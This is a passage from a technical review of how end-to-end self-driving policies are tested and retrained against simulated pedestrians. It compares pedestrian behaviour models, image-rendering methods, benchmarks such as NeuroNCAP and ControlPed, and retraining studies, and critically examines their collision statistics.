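Wang, Ebel and colleagues checked whether a simulated pedestrian showed ten behaviours that earlier studies had found in real pedestrians. They simulated 6,000 crossings in random traffic and ran controlled trials, usually with 100 runs per condition. The pedestrian accepted long gaps more often than short ones. It also set off earlier when a braking car stopped 8 metres before the crossing instead of 4. In dense traffic it hesitated more, turned back more often and was more likely to cross lane by lane.

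Like real people, the simulated pedestrian was more willing to cross in front of a faster car than a slower one when both would arrive in the same time. Four seconds from the crossing, a car at 50 km/h is 56 metres away and one at 30 km/h is only 33 metres away, so the faster car may look safer. This behaviour is useful in a test because the faster car would do more harm in a collision.

Most of these checks test the direction of an effect, not its size, and some are weak. To test for impatience, the researchers offered the pedestrian the same gap repeatedly and plotted the cumulative share of runs in which it had crossed. The curve rose, but it would also rise for a pedestrian with the same small chance of accepting every gap. A rise in the chance of accepting each new gap would be evidence of impatience.

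The model's pedestrians also do not differ from one another, walk only along marked crossings and do not reason about what a parked vehicle might hide. Wang, Dogar and colleagues likewise tested their pedestrians only at an unobstructed zebra crossing. Neither study therefore provides a validated model of a child running out from behind a van.

### What the collision rates mean

The pedestrian trained by Wang, Ebel and colleagues reached the other side in 82.3% of 10,000 simulated crossings, did not cross within a minute in 10.2% and had a collision in 7.5%. CARLA's walker had a collision in 23.3% of 2,000 runs. The difference is much too large to be due to chance, even with fewer runs for the walker.

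Still, a collision rate of 7.5% is far too high to be realistic. Someone who crossed two roads a day at that rate would have a collision about once a week. The researchers also disabled yielding to pedestrians in the simulated traffic, so the figure measures how well the pedestrian avoids cars that don't give way and doesn't measure the safety of a driving policy. A lower rate also doesn't prove that the pedestrian is more human-like, since one that never left the kerb would have no collisions.

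The simulated pedestrian's behaviour also depends on the traffic it was trained in. On a new map its collision rate rose to 9.5%, and further training there reduced it to 8.2%. After further training in slower, lighter traffic with more courteous drivers, it hesitated and retreated less. A company would need to adjust such a model to each city before relying on its results there.

### Using human-like pedestrians to tune a car

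In January 2026, Wang, Dogar and colleagues used COMMOTIONS to adjust CARLA's rule-based car. They varied only the distance at which the car starts an emergency stop, from 4 to 25 metres. They first created 100 simulated people and searched for the starting time that gave each one the shortest post-encroachment time. For eight of them, the shortest post-encroachment time was below the study's safety limit of 1.5 seconds.

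The researchers then looked for the braking distance that delayed the car least while keeping all eight cases above 1.5 seconds and braking no harder than 2.5 m/s². They repeated this with eight randomly chosen COMMOTIONS cases and with the jaywalker. Finally, they ran every version of the car on the original 100 cases.

| Cases used for tuning | Shortest post-encroachment time | Runs with abrupt braking | Average time lost |
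|---|---|---|---|
| None (original car) | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Eight riskiest COMMOTIONS cases | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random COMMOTIONS cases | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalker | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning on the riskiest cases removed all the near misses, while tuning on random cases did not. But the version tuned on the riskiest cases had an advantage, because the 100 final cases included the eight used to tune it. A fair comparison would use 100 new people.

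The researchers conclude that the jaywalker made the car too cautious. The car braked abruptly in 38% of runs, compared with 17% after tuning on human-like risky cases. The time lost is much weaker evidence, since a delay of 0.25 seconds is trivial. A learned driving policy has no single braking distance to adjust, so engineers would have to retrain it on the risky cases.

### Three ways to produce camera images

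A rule-based car can use the pedestrian's position directly, while an end-to-end model needs new images from all its cameras at every step, taken from wherever its last action put the car.

Game engines such as the one behind CARLA draw camera images from hand-built 3D models. Testers can place a pedestrian anywhere and know exactly where everything is. *REAP* (2026) describes CARLA's vehicle dynamics as robust, but says that its hand-built models look noticeably different from real scenes. A policy trained on real images may therefore fail because the simulated pedestrian looks unfamiliar.

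3D Gaussian splatting uses recordings to reconstruct a real scene as a very large number of small, semi-transparent coloured blobs. A program adjusts their position, shape, colour and opacity until the images drawn from the recorded camera positions match the real ones. It can then also draw the scene from nearby positions. Pedestrians and vehicles have their own sets of blobs, so testers can move them separately. The images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded route, because the cameras did not record some of the surfaces that come into view. In the van scene, the images would get worse when the policy swerves, which is also when the test becomes informative.

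A generative video world model is a network trained on thousands of hours of driving video. It predicts the next images from the previous ones, the car's action and usually a layout of the road and its users. It can show streets and weather that nobody recorded, but everything in the images is a prediction. According to an article by the University of York, such models learn what tends to occur together, while a safety assessment must establish what happens when someone deliberately changes one condition. For example, if pedestrians in the training videos nearly always wait for fast cars, the generated pedestrians may also wait.

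| Method | Source of the images | Can the car leave the recorded route? | Main weakness for pedestrian tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game engine | Hand-built 3D models | Yes, anywhere on the map | People and streets look artificial |
| Gaussian splatting | Recordings of one place | A short way | Surfaces the cameras never saw |
| Generative world model | Patterns learned from many videos | Yes | Plausible but wrong details |

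### What Waymo, Wayve and NVIDIA have published

Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive environments. The Waymo model produces camera images and LiDAR data. Engineers can control the car's actions and the positions of other road users, and change the weather or time of day with a written instruction. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam videos into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. However, Waymo's announcement contains no measurements of whether its driving software responds to generated images as it does to real ones.

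Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a generator with direct control over the position, orientation and size of each road user, and over features such as pedestrian crossings. Its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and learned from ten times as much data, according to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. GAIA-3 also has a mode for generating safety-critical scenarios. The magazine reports Wayve's claims that early simulated tests closely matched real driving and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell fivefold. A close match would be more important than sharper images, but outsiders would need paired simulated and real results for scenes with pedestrians to judge Wayve's claim.

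NVIDIA offers tools for both reconstruction and generation. NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* describes NuRec, software that turns driving logs into Gaussian splatting scenes. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* presents AlpaSim, an open-source simulator that runs a policy in closed loop.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a world model that generates AlpaSim's camera images in real time. It was trained on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries. The single-camera version produces 68 images per second on one high-end processor.

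OmniDreams receives each pedestrian as a box that moves along a path. A tester can decide where a child is, but the network fills in details such as the child's posture and clothing. The system normally gets these paths in advance, for example from a recording, so simulating a pedestrian who reacts to the car would require a separate behaviour model to move the box.

The four-camera version generates 16 images at a time, about half a second of video at the training data's 30 images per second. If the policy can act only between batches, it may respond half a second late, and the car in the van scene would then have to brake much harder.

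World models also have few real collisions to learn from, so *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) adds artificial ones from game engines and video generators. The other road users that behave dangerously in its CARLA data are vehicles, not pedestrians. Testers need realistic images of the second or two before impact, when the policy still has time to react, but not of the impact itself, because the simulator can calculate contact from positions.

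### ControlPed: from 10,352 videos to 88 test scenes

*Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ControlPed, a system that combines dangerous pedestrian behaviour with reconstructed streets. The researchers began with 10,352 traffic videos from YouTube and public datasets. Software tracked the road users, estimated the camera's position and fitted a 3D body to each pedestrian, which left 3,497 usable clips. The researchers obtained 422 scenarios from these clips, with 566 conflicts between a vehicle and a pedestrian. For fixed cameras, they calculated distances by assuming an average human height, so these may be wrong in videos that mostly show children.

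A diffusion network generates the pedestrian's path. It first learned ordinary walking from 700 nuScenes scenes and then learned from the conflicts, which the researchers multiplied by bending the recorded paths in new directions. A separate program decides where the pedestrian should meet the vehicle. It gives each reachable moment τ on the vehicle's future path a cost,

cost(τ) = Δψ/π + |u − u₀|/u_max,

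where Δψ is the angle the pedestrian would have to turn, u is the speed needed to get there in time, u₀ is the current speed and u_max is the highest speed allowed. The program usually picks a moment with a low cost, so the pedestrian doesn't have to change course or speed much. It updates the pedestrian's direction every 0.4 seconds.

In a test on 92 nuScenes conflicts, 30.4% of the generated paths led to a collision, and 73.5% made a simple simulated driver brake harder than 3 m/s². An older generator, Adv-BMT, caused collisions in 75% of cases, but its paths were much less realistic.

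A second diffusion network generates the pedestrian's body movements. It describes each frame with 135 numbers. The path determines two of them, and the network fills in the other 133 to match a written description of the movement. It learned from 586 clips of people moving along and 271 of people reacting to danger. The program adds one of these reactions at the point of conflict.

To produce the images, Liu and colleagues reconstructed nuScenes scenes with OmniRe, a Gaussian splatting method, and inserted the moving pedestrian. They used LiDAR measurements of the ground to keep the pedestrian's feet from floating above it or sinking into it. After inspecting the results by eye, they kept 88 scenes.

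### Results for seven end-to-end models

The researchers tested seven published models on the reconstructed scenes before and after adding the dangerous pedestrian. They gave each model a composite score that combines route completion, collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort.

| Model | Composite score | No-collision score | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 94.6 → 51.9 | 99.0 → 86.2 | 99.0 → 62.8 |
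| SSR | 95.1 → 51.1 | 98.6 → 84.6 | 100.0 → 62.7 |
| VAD | 92.7 → 50.8 | 97.6 → 84.3 | 99.6 → 63.7 |
| SparseDrive | 94.3 → 50.6 | 98.5 → 85.2 | 100.0 → 62.2 |
| LAW | 92.8 → 49.7 | 97.7 → 84.2 | 100.0 → 62.8 |
| LTF | 90.0 → 47.7 | 96.7 → 84.4 | 98.8 → 60.7 |
| UniAD | 62.4 → 30.2 | 90.1 → 79.2 | 80.7 → 47.2 |
| Average | 88.8 → 47.4 | 96.9 → 84.0 | 96.9 → 60.3 |

The composite score fell by 41.4 points, almost half, but the no-collision score fell by only 12.9. Most of the difference comes from route completion, because a route ends as soon as a plan leads to a collision within half a second. The drop in the composite score therefore reflects the scoring rule as much as the driving. Dividing the average composite score by average route completion gives 0.92 before and 0.79 after. If the models had completed as much of their routes as before, the composite score would have been roughly 76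 instead of 47.

The test was also open-loop. Suppose a model plans to brake when the car is two seconds from the pedestrian, but the car keeps approaching at its recorded speed of 8 m/s. With half a second left, the pedestrian is four metres away. Even if the car then braked at 7 m/s², it would travel 3.1 metres in that half second and still have most of its speed. A model that responded correctly at first can therefore fail because the test never applied its braking.

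All seven models lost between 33 and 39 points of route completion, although their designs differ considerably. This suggests that many routes ended because of how the researchers arranged the scene, not because of a weakness in a particular model. Liu and colleagues did not report a score for a planner that knows the pedestrian's path, which would have shown how many collisions were avoidable.

The comfort score offers some evidence of a real failure. Emergency braking would normally lower it, but the score fell by only 0.4 points, so the models probably rarely planned to brake hard. This fits the weak responses that Yang and colleagues found when they removed pedestrians from real images. Researchers could repeat that comparison with ControlPed's scenes, which exist with and without the added pedestrian.

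### The gap between real and simulated images

The scores before and after inserting the pedestrian both come from reconstructed scenes, so differences between those scenes and real streets don't explain the drop. But the inserted pedestrian could still look wrong, and the network may respond abnormally even to one that looks realistic to a person.

Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues (*FlowSim*, 2026) measured the gap between real and simulated images by its effect on planning. They gave a policy, without retraining it, a real image and a simulated image of the same moment, and calculated the distance between the two planned paths. The plan for the real image served as the reference, so the measure doesn't depend on whether that plan was good.

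| Simulated images | Policy | Average shift of the path | Shift at its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniRe reconstruction | TransFuser | 0.61 m | 1.60 m |
| SplatAD reconstruction, earlier images real | UniAD | 0.31 m | 0.64 m |
| SplatAD reconstruction, earlier images simulated | UniAD | 0.61 m | 1.19 m |
| DreamForge video generator, 0.5 s ahead | UniAD | 0.30 m | 0.61 m |
| DreamForge video generator, 4 s ahead | UniAD | 0.99 m | 2.07 m |

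UniAD also uses earlier images, and its plans shifted about twice as far when SplatAD rendered those too. In a closed-loop test, every image after the start is simulated, so the larger shift is the relevant one. DreamForge's errors also grew as it generated new images from its own earlier ones.

A good policy's plan moves by about 3.4 metres on average in response to the child at 12 metres. A shift of 0.61 metres would not hide that response, but it could easily hide the much weaker ones that Yang and colleagues measured. These averages also don't show whether a plan moved towards or away from the child.

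FlowSim, a program by Wu and colleagues, predicts the internal data that the policy's image-processing network would have produced, so the test needs no images. Two seconds ahead, this shifted TransFuser's plans by 0.52 metres on average, slightly less than OmniRe's images did, and each step took only 0.06 seconds. But FlowSim must be trained separately for each driving model, and its input already includes each road user's position. It may therefore miss cases in which the policy's own network would have overlooked a child in dark clothing.

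None of these comparisons works for an invented scene, because there is no real image to compare it with. As an approximate check, testers can take recordings that contain a real pedestrian, replace that person with a simulated one on the same path, and see whether the policy still leaves the pedestrian as much room.

A collision in simulation therefore justifies further tests but does not yet prove a fault in the policy. If the planned path ends 30 centimetres too far forward, a typical rendering error could explain it. If the car drives through the child's position without slowing, and does so again in a different simulator with the child in different clothing, a fault in the policy is much more likely. A trial with a dummy on a closed track can then confirm the fault.

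A false pass in simulation is harder to find than a false failure. A simulated child with unnaturally sharp edges may be easier to recognise than a real one, so a policy can pass in simulation and still hit a child on the road. Testers will miss this if they investigate only the failures, so they also need to repeat some of the passed scenes on the track, particularly those in which the car stopped just in time.

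## Collision rates in simulated tests, before and after retraining

Researchers have tested end-to-end models in thousands of simulated runs through dangerous scenes and retrained some on similar scenes. Retraining often cuts the collision rate by half or more. But most of these scenes contain no pedestrians, and in those that do, a policy can lower its collision rate by driving less.

### Pedestrians in Safe2Drive

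Safe2Drive, the benchmark that includes the stormy-night collisions with a child, has 100 scenarios in CARLA. Pedestrians and other vulnerable road users are the subject of 25. In ten of those, someone runs across the road or stands at a junction, and in the other 15 a bus, a construction vehicle or a building hides the person at first. The remaining 75 scenarios cover roadworks. Sahu and colleagues ran LEAD and SimLingo on all 100 without retraining them. The table converts their percentages into numbers of routes.

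| Type of route | LEAD: collision | LEAD: success | SimLingo: collision | SimLingo: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaywalking (10) | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Hidden road user (15) | 9 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| Roadworks (75) | 27 | 26 | 34 | 30 |

Both policies had a collision on a large share of the pedestrian routes, but ten routes are too few to estimate either rate precisely. Seven collisions in ten routes are consistent with a true rate of about 35% to 93%, and five in ten with about 19% to 81%, so the table can't show which policy is safer around pedestrians. The collision columns also include collisions with things other than pedestrians, such as when a car avoids the child and then hits another car.

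The pedestrian rows also contradict Bench2Drive's rules, under which a route with a collision can't be a success. SimLingo has 12 successes and 6 collisions on 15 routes, so at least three routes must have been counted as both. The paper doesn't explain why.

The effect of fog and night on pedestrian collisions is unknown, because the weather comparison pools all 100 routes and lists only failures other than pedestrian collisions. SimLingo hit fixed objects on 6 of 34 routes on a clear day, 4 of 33 in fog at dusk and 16 of 33 on a stormy night. LEAD hit them on 9, 10 and 7 routes, respectively. Sahu and colleagues suggest that cars may need LiDAR and radar in bad weather, which is plausible for roadworks. On the pedestrian routes, however, LEAD had more collisions than SimLingo, although it has both sensors.

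Sahu and colleagues also propose a SafeDriving Score, which multiplies a route's score by 0.8 for every collision in which the car had not slowed beforehand. This and the other safety penalties lower LEAD's average only from 39.95 to 36.88. A comfort factor, the share of short driving segments without harsh braking, acceleration or turning, then lowers it to 11.85. An emergency stop for a child could reduce that factor, so the final score is a poor guide to pedestrian safety.

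### What NeuroNCAP simulates

Much of the evidence on retraining comes from NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark modelled on the collision-avoidance tests of Euro NCAP, Europe's safety-rating programme for new cars. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (*NeuroNCAP*, 2024) built it from 14 nuScenes recordings. For each recording, they trained a neural radiance field, a network that can draw the recorded street from new viewpoints. A simple vehicle model moves the car along the planned path, and the network draws the next camera images from the car's new position.

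Every run starts about four seconds before a collision that will happen unless the car changes speed or direction. The other road user is stationary in the car's lane, approaching head-on in that lane, or crossing from the side. Braking can prevent the stationary and side collisions, but in the head-on case the car has to steer. The researchers run each scenario 100 times with small random changes. The score for a run is

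score = 5 if there is no collision, and otherwise 4 × max(0, 1 − v/v₀),

where v is the relative speed at impact and v₀ is the impact speed if the car had done nothing. Halving the impact speed therefore earns 2 points.

Ljungbergh and colleagues excluded pedestrians from NeuroNCAP's simulated collisions because its renderer can move only rigid objects, and a walking person changes shape. They describe the benchmark as a necessary but not sufficient condition for good driving, and a policy with a perfect score could still fail to brake for a pedestrian.

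### Detected vehicles that the policy still hit

Some end-to-end models also output a list of detected objects, so when one crashes in NeuroNCAP, researchers can check whether it had detected the other vehicle. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* does this for DiffusionDrive. The paper counts a vehicle as detected if it appeared in at least half of the policy's detections while it was between 5 and 35 metres away.

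| Result | Detected | Not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 27.8% | 1.2% |
| No collision | 65.3% | 5.7% |

DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions (27.8 / 29.0), and SparseDrive in 95.8%. DiffusionDrive's figure stays between 89.3% and 97.8% under stricter and looser definitions of detection. The researchers conclude that planning is the main problem, and they retrain only that part of the network.

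The conclusion is reasonable for these scenes, but the 95.9% is weaker evidence than it seems, because DiffusionDrive also detected the vehicle in 92% of the runs that ended safely. In about a tenth of the runs with a stationary vehicle, the policy mostly failed to detect it but never crashed. The planner may have used information that is missing from the list of detections.

We also can't assume the result holds for pedestrians. A car visible for four seconds is much easier to detect than a child who appears from behind a van. A policy could miss the child in the first half of the images and still pass the 50% threshold, but by then it might be too late to brake. Removing pedestrians from real images, as Yang and colleagues did, gives more direct evidence of weak planning around people.

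### Fifteen vehicles and one pedestrian

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of one policy drive all the moving vehicles. Their simulator used a map of Tartu, Estonia, with up to 48 parked vehicles per scene and pedestrians who cross on fixed paths. The better of their two policies then drove the routes of three CARLA benchmarks three times each. It was involved in 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian.

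The lower number of pedestrian collisions doesn't mean that the policy was more careful around pedestrians. To compare the two, we would need to know how many times it met each kind of road user, which Sisask and colleagues don't report. If the policy had been on a collision course with a vehicle 300 times and with a pedestrian 20 times, both collision rates would be 5%. The pedestrian rate is also very uncertain because there was only one such collision, which is compatible with an expected number between about 0.03 and 5.6.

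The collisions also had different causes. Of the 15 vehicle collisions, three were other cars running into the back of the policy's car, one was a head-on crash with a car in the wrong lane, and one came from a route that began with the vehicles already touching. In the pedestrian collision, the pedestrian appeared on the road so close to the car that it had little time to react.

In this case, the policy's inputs are better evidence than any collision count of whether it can tell pedestrians from other objects. It receives each object's position, size, direction and speed, but not its class, because the perception software on the researchers' real car doesn't distinguish pedestrians from vehicles. The policy might learn to treat small, slow objects differently, but it can't tell a child from a box of the same size that moves in the same way. The reward has no separate term for pedestrians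 either, though the penalty for hitting a vehicle grows with speed.

Sisask and colleagues learned more from 64 constructed scenes at zebra crossings. When a pedestrian waited at the roadside, the policy stopped in 39% of scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14%, passed behind them in 71% and passed in front of them in 15%. The researchers count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, so the policy yielded in 85% of these scenes. The roughly ten cases of a car cutting in front of a pedestrian reveal a problem that a single collision would not. Every policy tested on these scenes also meets the same number of pedestrians.

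### Retraining on generated failures

A generated failure becomes a training example once it is paired with a path that avoids the crash. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) made such examples from 53 reconstructed nuScenes scenes. Their program picks a point on the car's recorded path and looks for a route that would bring another vehicle there at the same moment, so that the car would crash if it followed its recorded path. It then calculates a swerve or a stop that avoids the crash and renders the camera images along this safe path. Of 1,060 attempts, 979 gave a feasible route for the other vehicle. The researchers selected 259 of these and kept 188 after checking the images.

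The researchers trained two policies, UniAD and SparseDrive, on 100 of the generated scenes mixed with 100 ordinary ones, and left the parts of the network that process images unchanged. SparseDrive chooses from a fixed set of 18 candidate paths, which contained few evasive manoeuvres, so the researchers added nine from the generated scenes. Adding these paths without retraining raised SparseDrive's collision rate in NeuroNCAP from 52.7% to 57.0%, but training it to choose from the larger set reduced the rate to 28.2%.

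*Model-Aware Generation* instead looks for scenes in which one particular policy fails. Hanselmann and colleagues' search left the policy's network out of the gradient, but here the researchers copied the network's planning component and added a small network that gives it object positions instead of images. The search can therefore calculate how changing the attacking vehicle's path would change the policy's plan, without rendering images.

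The program searches for attacks with different timings and angles. It then looks for an escape that stays four metres clear of the attacker after a one-second delay, and discards the 15% of attacks that have no such escape. A video generator renders only the final 50 scenes for each policy. After the policies were retrained on these scenes, collision rates in NeuroNCAP fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. For each policy, the search took about 30 hours of GPU time and generating the images took another 70.

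Neither study includes pedestrians among the threats. *Model-Aware Generation* lists this as a limitation, and CriticalScenes covers only vehicles. Both show that a small number of well-chosen failures can change a policy considerably, but neither tests whether 50 scenes with children would do the same.

### Why SparseDrive has two different starting points

Both studies tested a released version of SparseDrive in NeuroNCAP, but one measured a collision rate of 52.7% before retraining and the other 28.0%.

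| SparseDrive in NeuroNCAP | CriticalScenes | Model-aware generation |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate before retraining | 52.7% | 28.0% |
| Collision rate after retraining | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Relative reduction | 46% | 56% |
| Stationary-vehicle collisions before retraining | 56.3% | at most 6.5% |

The last figure follows from the scoring formula. A run with a collision scores at most 4 out of 5, so it loses at least one point, and the average score in the stationary scenes was 4.935. Both studies give the three types of scene equal weight in their averages, so the stationary scenes account for at least two thirds of the gap between the two starting points.

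Neither paper explains the difference. One possible cause is a correction step between planning and driving. *SparseDrive* (2024) describes a step that lowers the scores of candidate paths that would lead to a collision with a detected road user. In an open-loop test, this step reduced the collision rate from 0.12% to 0.08%, while an older correction method raised it to 0.30%. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) notes that only some of the policies in published NeuroNCAP results use such processing.

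If only one of the two studies used SparseDrive's correction step, the difference between their results should be largest for stationary vehicles, since a parked car's future position is easy to predict. *Model-Aware Generation* says it left the released software unchanged. CriticalScenes doesn't mention the step, so this explanation remains a guess. Different versions of the benchmark could also explain the difference.

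The final rates of 28.2% and 12.2% can't show which method works better, because the first study's retrained policy did no better than the second study's original one. Each reduction is meaningful only within its own study, where the researchers presumably ran the policy the same way before and after retraining. To compare the methods, someone would have to retrain identical copies of SparseDrive, one on each set of scenes, and test both with the same settings.

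### Why gains may not transfer

Retraining can lower a policy's collision rate on one generator's scenes without lowering it on another's. *Model-Aware Generation* reports a comparison in which DiffusionDrive was retrained on scenes in the style of Challenger, a generator whose vehicles pass close to the car without hitting it. The policy's collision rate fell from 1.67% to 0.63% in Challenger's own open-loop test but rose slightly, to 38.8%, in NeuroNCAP. The policy had learned to match the recorded drivers in Challenger's scenes, who don't react to the other vehicle, but avoiding a collision in NeuroNCAP requires reacting.

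Retraining on scenes generated against one policy helps another policy less. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell to 19.2% after retraining on scenes generated against it, but only to 30.8% with scenes generated against SparseDrive. The gap was smaller for SparseDrive, whose rate was 12.2% with its own scenes and 15.7% with DiffusionDrive's. The scenes generated against DiffusionDrive mostly involved vehicles cutting in, while those generated against SparseDrive were more varied. A company that replaces its policy would therefore need to search for failures again.

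Testers must also keep test scenes out of training. Otherwise, a policy can learn to brake in front of one particular blue van and pass the test without responding to the child. Moving the child by a metre doesn't make a new test if the street and the van are the same. Theocharous and colleagues therefore put all versions of a given street in the same set, either training or test. *Model-Aware Generation* uses only streets from the nuScenes training recordings, while NeuroNCAP uses the validation recordings.

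Test results can also leak into a policy, less obviously, when they are used to choose which version to report. In CriticalScenes, SparseDrive's closed-loop results were best after the second pass through the training data and then got worse, so Theocharous and colleagues reported that version. NeuroNCAP is the only closed-loop test in the paper. If they used it to choose the version, the 28.2% collision rate is probably somewhat too low, although this could hardly explain the whole reduction from 52.7%.

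### Retraining on hidden pedestrians

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, retrained policies on something very close to the van scene. They inserted a parked vehicle into reconstructed nuScenes streets, and an adult or child who walks out from behind it. The car approaches at 4 m/s, and the pedestrian becomes visible when the time to collision, d, is between 1.1 and 2 seconds. After half a second's delay, a car that stops one metre short must brake at

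a = 8/(4d − 3) m/s²,

which is 5.7 m/s² for the shortest time and 1.6 m/s² for the longest.

For every scene with a pedestrian, the researchers made a control scene with the same parked vehicle and no pedestrian. A simple program with access to all positions demonstrated the correct driving for both. It slows to 4 m/s before reaching the parked vehicle in both scenes, then stops if a pedestrian appears.

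After each round of retraining, the researchers test the policy on a development set and generate more scenes for the times to collision at which it fails most often. They call this feedback a data flywheel. They also use the development set to choose the best version of the policy, and use a separate sealed set only for the final results. The sealed set has 200 scenarios, 40 of which involve children, but the 200 come from just 20 streets.

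Five rounds of retraining raised the share of collision-free plans on the sealed set from 26.1% to 57.9% for AutoVLA and from 39.0% to 76.5% for ReCogDrive, another vision-language-action model. Most of the gain came from slowing down before reaching the parked vehicle. The share of cases in which the model shortened its plan appreciably once the pedestrian appeared rose from 9.0% to 11.5% for AutoVLA and from 4.5% to 18.5% for ReCogDrive. A policy that has learned only to slow near parked vehicles could still hit someone who steps out where no vehicle is parked.

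### Unnecessary braking

The control scenes show that retraining has drawbacks. Luo and colleagues also tested AutoVLA on camera recordings from a real Ford E-Transit van in an empty car park. In six runs, a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board was pulled out from behind a parked vehicle, and three control runs had no dummy. The rule-based program drove the van, and AutoVLA only planned paths for the recorded images.

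| AutoVLA on the van's recordings | Before retraining | After open-loop training | After further closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-free plans | 55.9% | 74.0% | 57.5% |
| Slows before the parked vehicle | 22.0% | 57.6% | 76.3% |
| Responds once the dummy appears | 62.3% | 29.8% | 47.4% |
| Brakes unnecessarily, no dummy | 0% | 12.8% | 5.1% |
| Progress, no dummy | 96.9% | 62.9% | 92.1% |

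Open-loop retraining made more of the plans collision-free, but in the control runs about one plan in eight now braked unnecessarily, and the plans covered only 63% of the distance that the program drove. AutoVLA responded less often to the dummy itself, so much of the improvement seems to come from driving more slowly everywhere near the parked vehicle. These percentages are rough because they come from nine runs in one car park.

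How much braking counts as unnecessary depends on the program that sets the standard. A plan fails only if its speed over the next half second is more than 1 m/s below the program's, and the program has already slowed down for the parked vehicle. If the program drove past at full speed, much more of the braking in the same plans would count as unnecessary.

A test without control scenes would favor the wrong policy. When Luo and colleagues left the control scenes out of ReCogDrive's training, the share of its plans without a collision in simulation rose from 75.1% to 94.4%. But its progress in scenes without a pedestrian fell from 66.9% to 22.4%, and it responded to pedestrians less often. LAW, a policy without a language model, avoided collisions in 96.7% of its plans before any retraining because it hardly moved.

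Planning methods can have the same problem. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a program that corrects a policy's path while the car drives. Removing the program's reward for progress reduced collisions on 36 simulated routes from 10 to 2, but it also reduced completed routes from 22 to 15. Collisions per kilometre fell from 3.18 to 0.79, so the drop in collisions wasn't only due to the car driving less. Because the rate per kilometre doesn't show that the car completed fewer routes, testers have to report unfinished routes too.

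Every NeuroNCAP run contains a vehicle on a collision course, so there are no control scenes without one. In *Model-Aware Generation*, training DiffusionDrive to brake as hard as possible in every scene of a scripted set reduced its collision rate from 37.5% to 33.1%. Training it on escapes calculated for the same scenes did only slightly better, at 30.8%. On a real street, constant hard braking would cause rear-end collisions and make the car useless. Both retraining studies also tested ordinary nuScenes driving. In CriticalScenes, retraining increased the distance between SparseDrive's plans and the human path from 0.95 to 1.62 metres after three seconds. Some of those plans may still be safe, but the change should be investigated.

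### When open-loop gains disappear

AutoVLA's better plans did not improve its driving in simulation. Luo and colleagues ran the policies in closed loop on 163 of the sealed scenarios. A safe pass means the car got past the pedestrian without a collision or another serious error.

| Policy and result | Before retraining | After open-loop training | After further closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|
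| AutoVLA hits the pedestrian | 35.6% | 74.9% | 12.3% |
| AutoVLA passes safely | 59.5% | 22.7% | 78.5% |
| ReCogDrive hits the pedestrian | 43.6% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| ReCogDrive passes safely | 15.3% | 42.9% | 85.9% |

Open-loop training doubled the rate at which AutoVLA hit pedestrians in closed loop, although more of its plans were collision-free in the open-loop test on the same kind of scene. Every image in the open-loop test comes from a position on the program's careful path. In closed loop, the policy might reach the parked vehicle at 5 m/s instead of 4. Its training examples don't include that situation, so one small error can lead to another.

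A policy can also keep postponing its braking. Suppose each plan continues at 4 m/s for half a second and then stops short of the child. Each plan is collision-free while there is room to stop. But the simulator carries out only the first half second before the policy replans, so if every new plan also starts with half a second at 4 m/s, the car never brakes. Luo and colleagues don't establish which of these mechanisms affected AutoVLA.

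Closed-loop training addresses both. The policy drives in the simulator, sometimes into situations caused by its own mistakes, and the rule-based program supplies the correct plan for each situation. The researchers add these examples to the training data and repeat the process. Skipping this step doesn't always cause harm. In CriticalScenes, SparseDrive improved in closed loop without it, but UniAD hardly did. UniAD's rate of planned collisions at three seconds fell from 9.6% to 3.6% on new generated scenes, but its collision rate in NeuroNCAP fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%, and its head-on and side collisions became slightly more frequent.

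Success in a closed-loop simulator may not carry over to a real vehicle either. Luo and colleagues let three versions of ReCogDrive control the van's speed in the car park, each making five runs towards the dummy. The original version passed safely once and the version retrained in open loop four times. The version retrained in closed loop, which had done best in simulation, passed safely twice. With so few runs, even the gap between one safe pass and four could be chance. If the original and open-loop versions were equally good, the open-loop version would still come out at least that far ahead about one time in ten.

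The speeds may help explain what happened. The open-loop version was driving at 2.87 m/s when the dummy appeared, and the closed-loop version at 4.36 m/s. No version brought the van to a complete stop. Luo and colleagues suggest that closed-loop training mainly improved the first half second of each plan, because the simulator used only that part, and made the rest worse. The van's computer also took about 0.8 seconds to produce a plan, during which a van at 4 m/s travels 3.2 metres. A company would need to simulate its car's actual delay during both retraining and the test that follows.

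## Deciding which collisions the policy should have avoided

Suppose a simulated child appears two metres in front of a car travelling at 8 m/s. Even a policy that braked at 8 m/s² without delay would need four metres to stop, and one that took longer than a quarter of a second to react would hit the child at full speed. Good and bad policies would both hit the child, so testers learn nothing about the policy from the collision.

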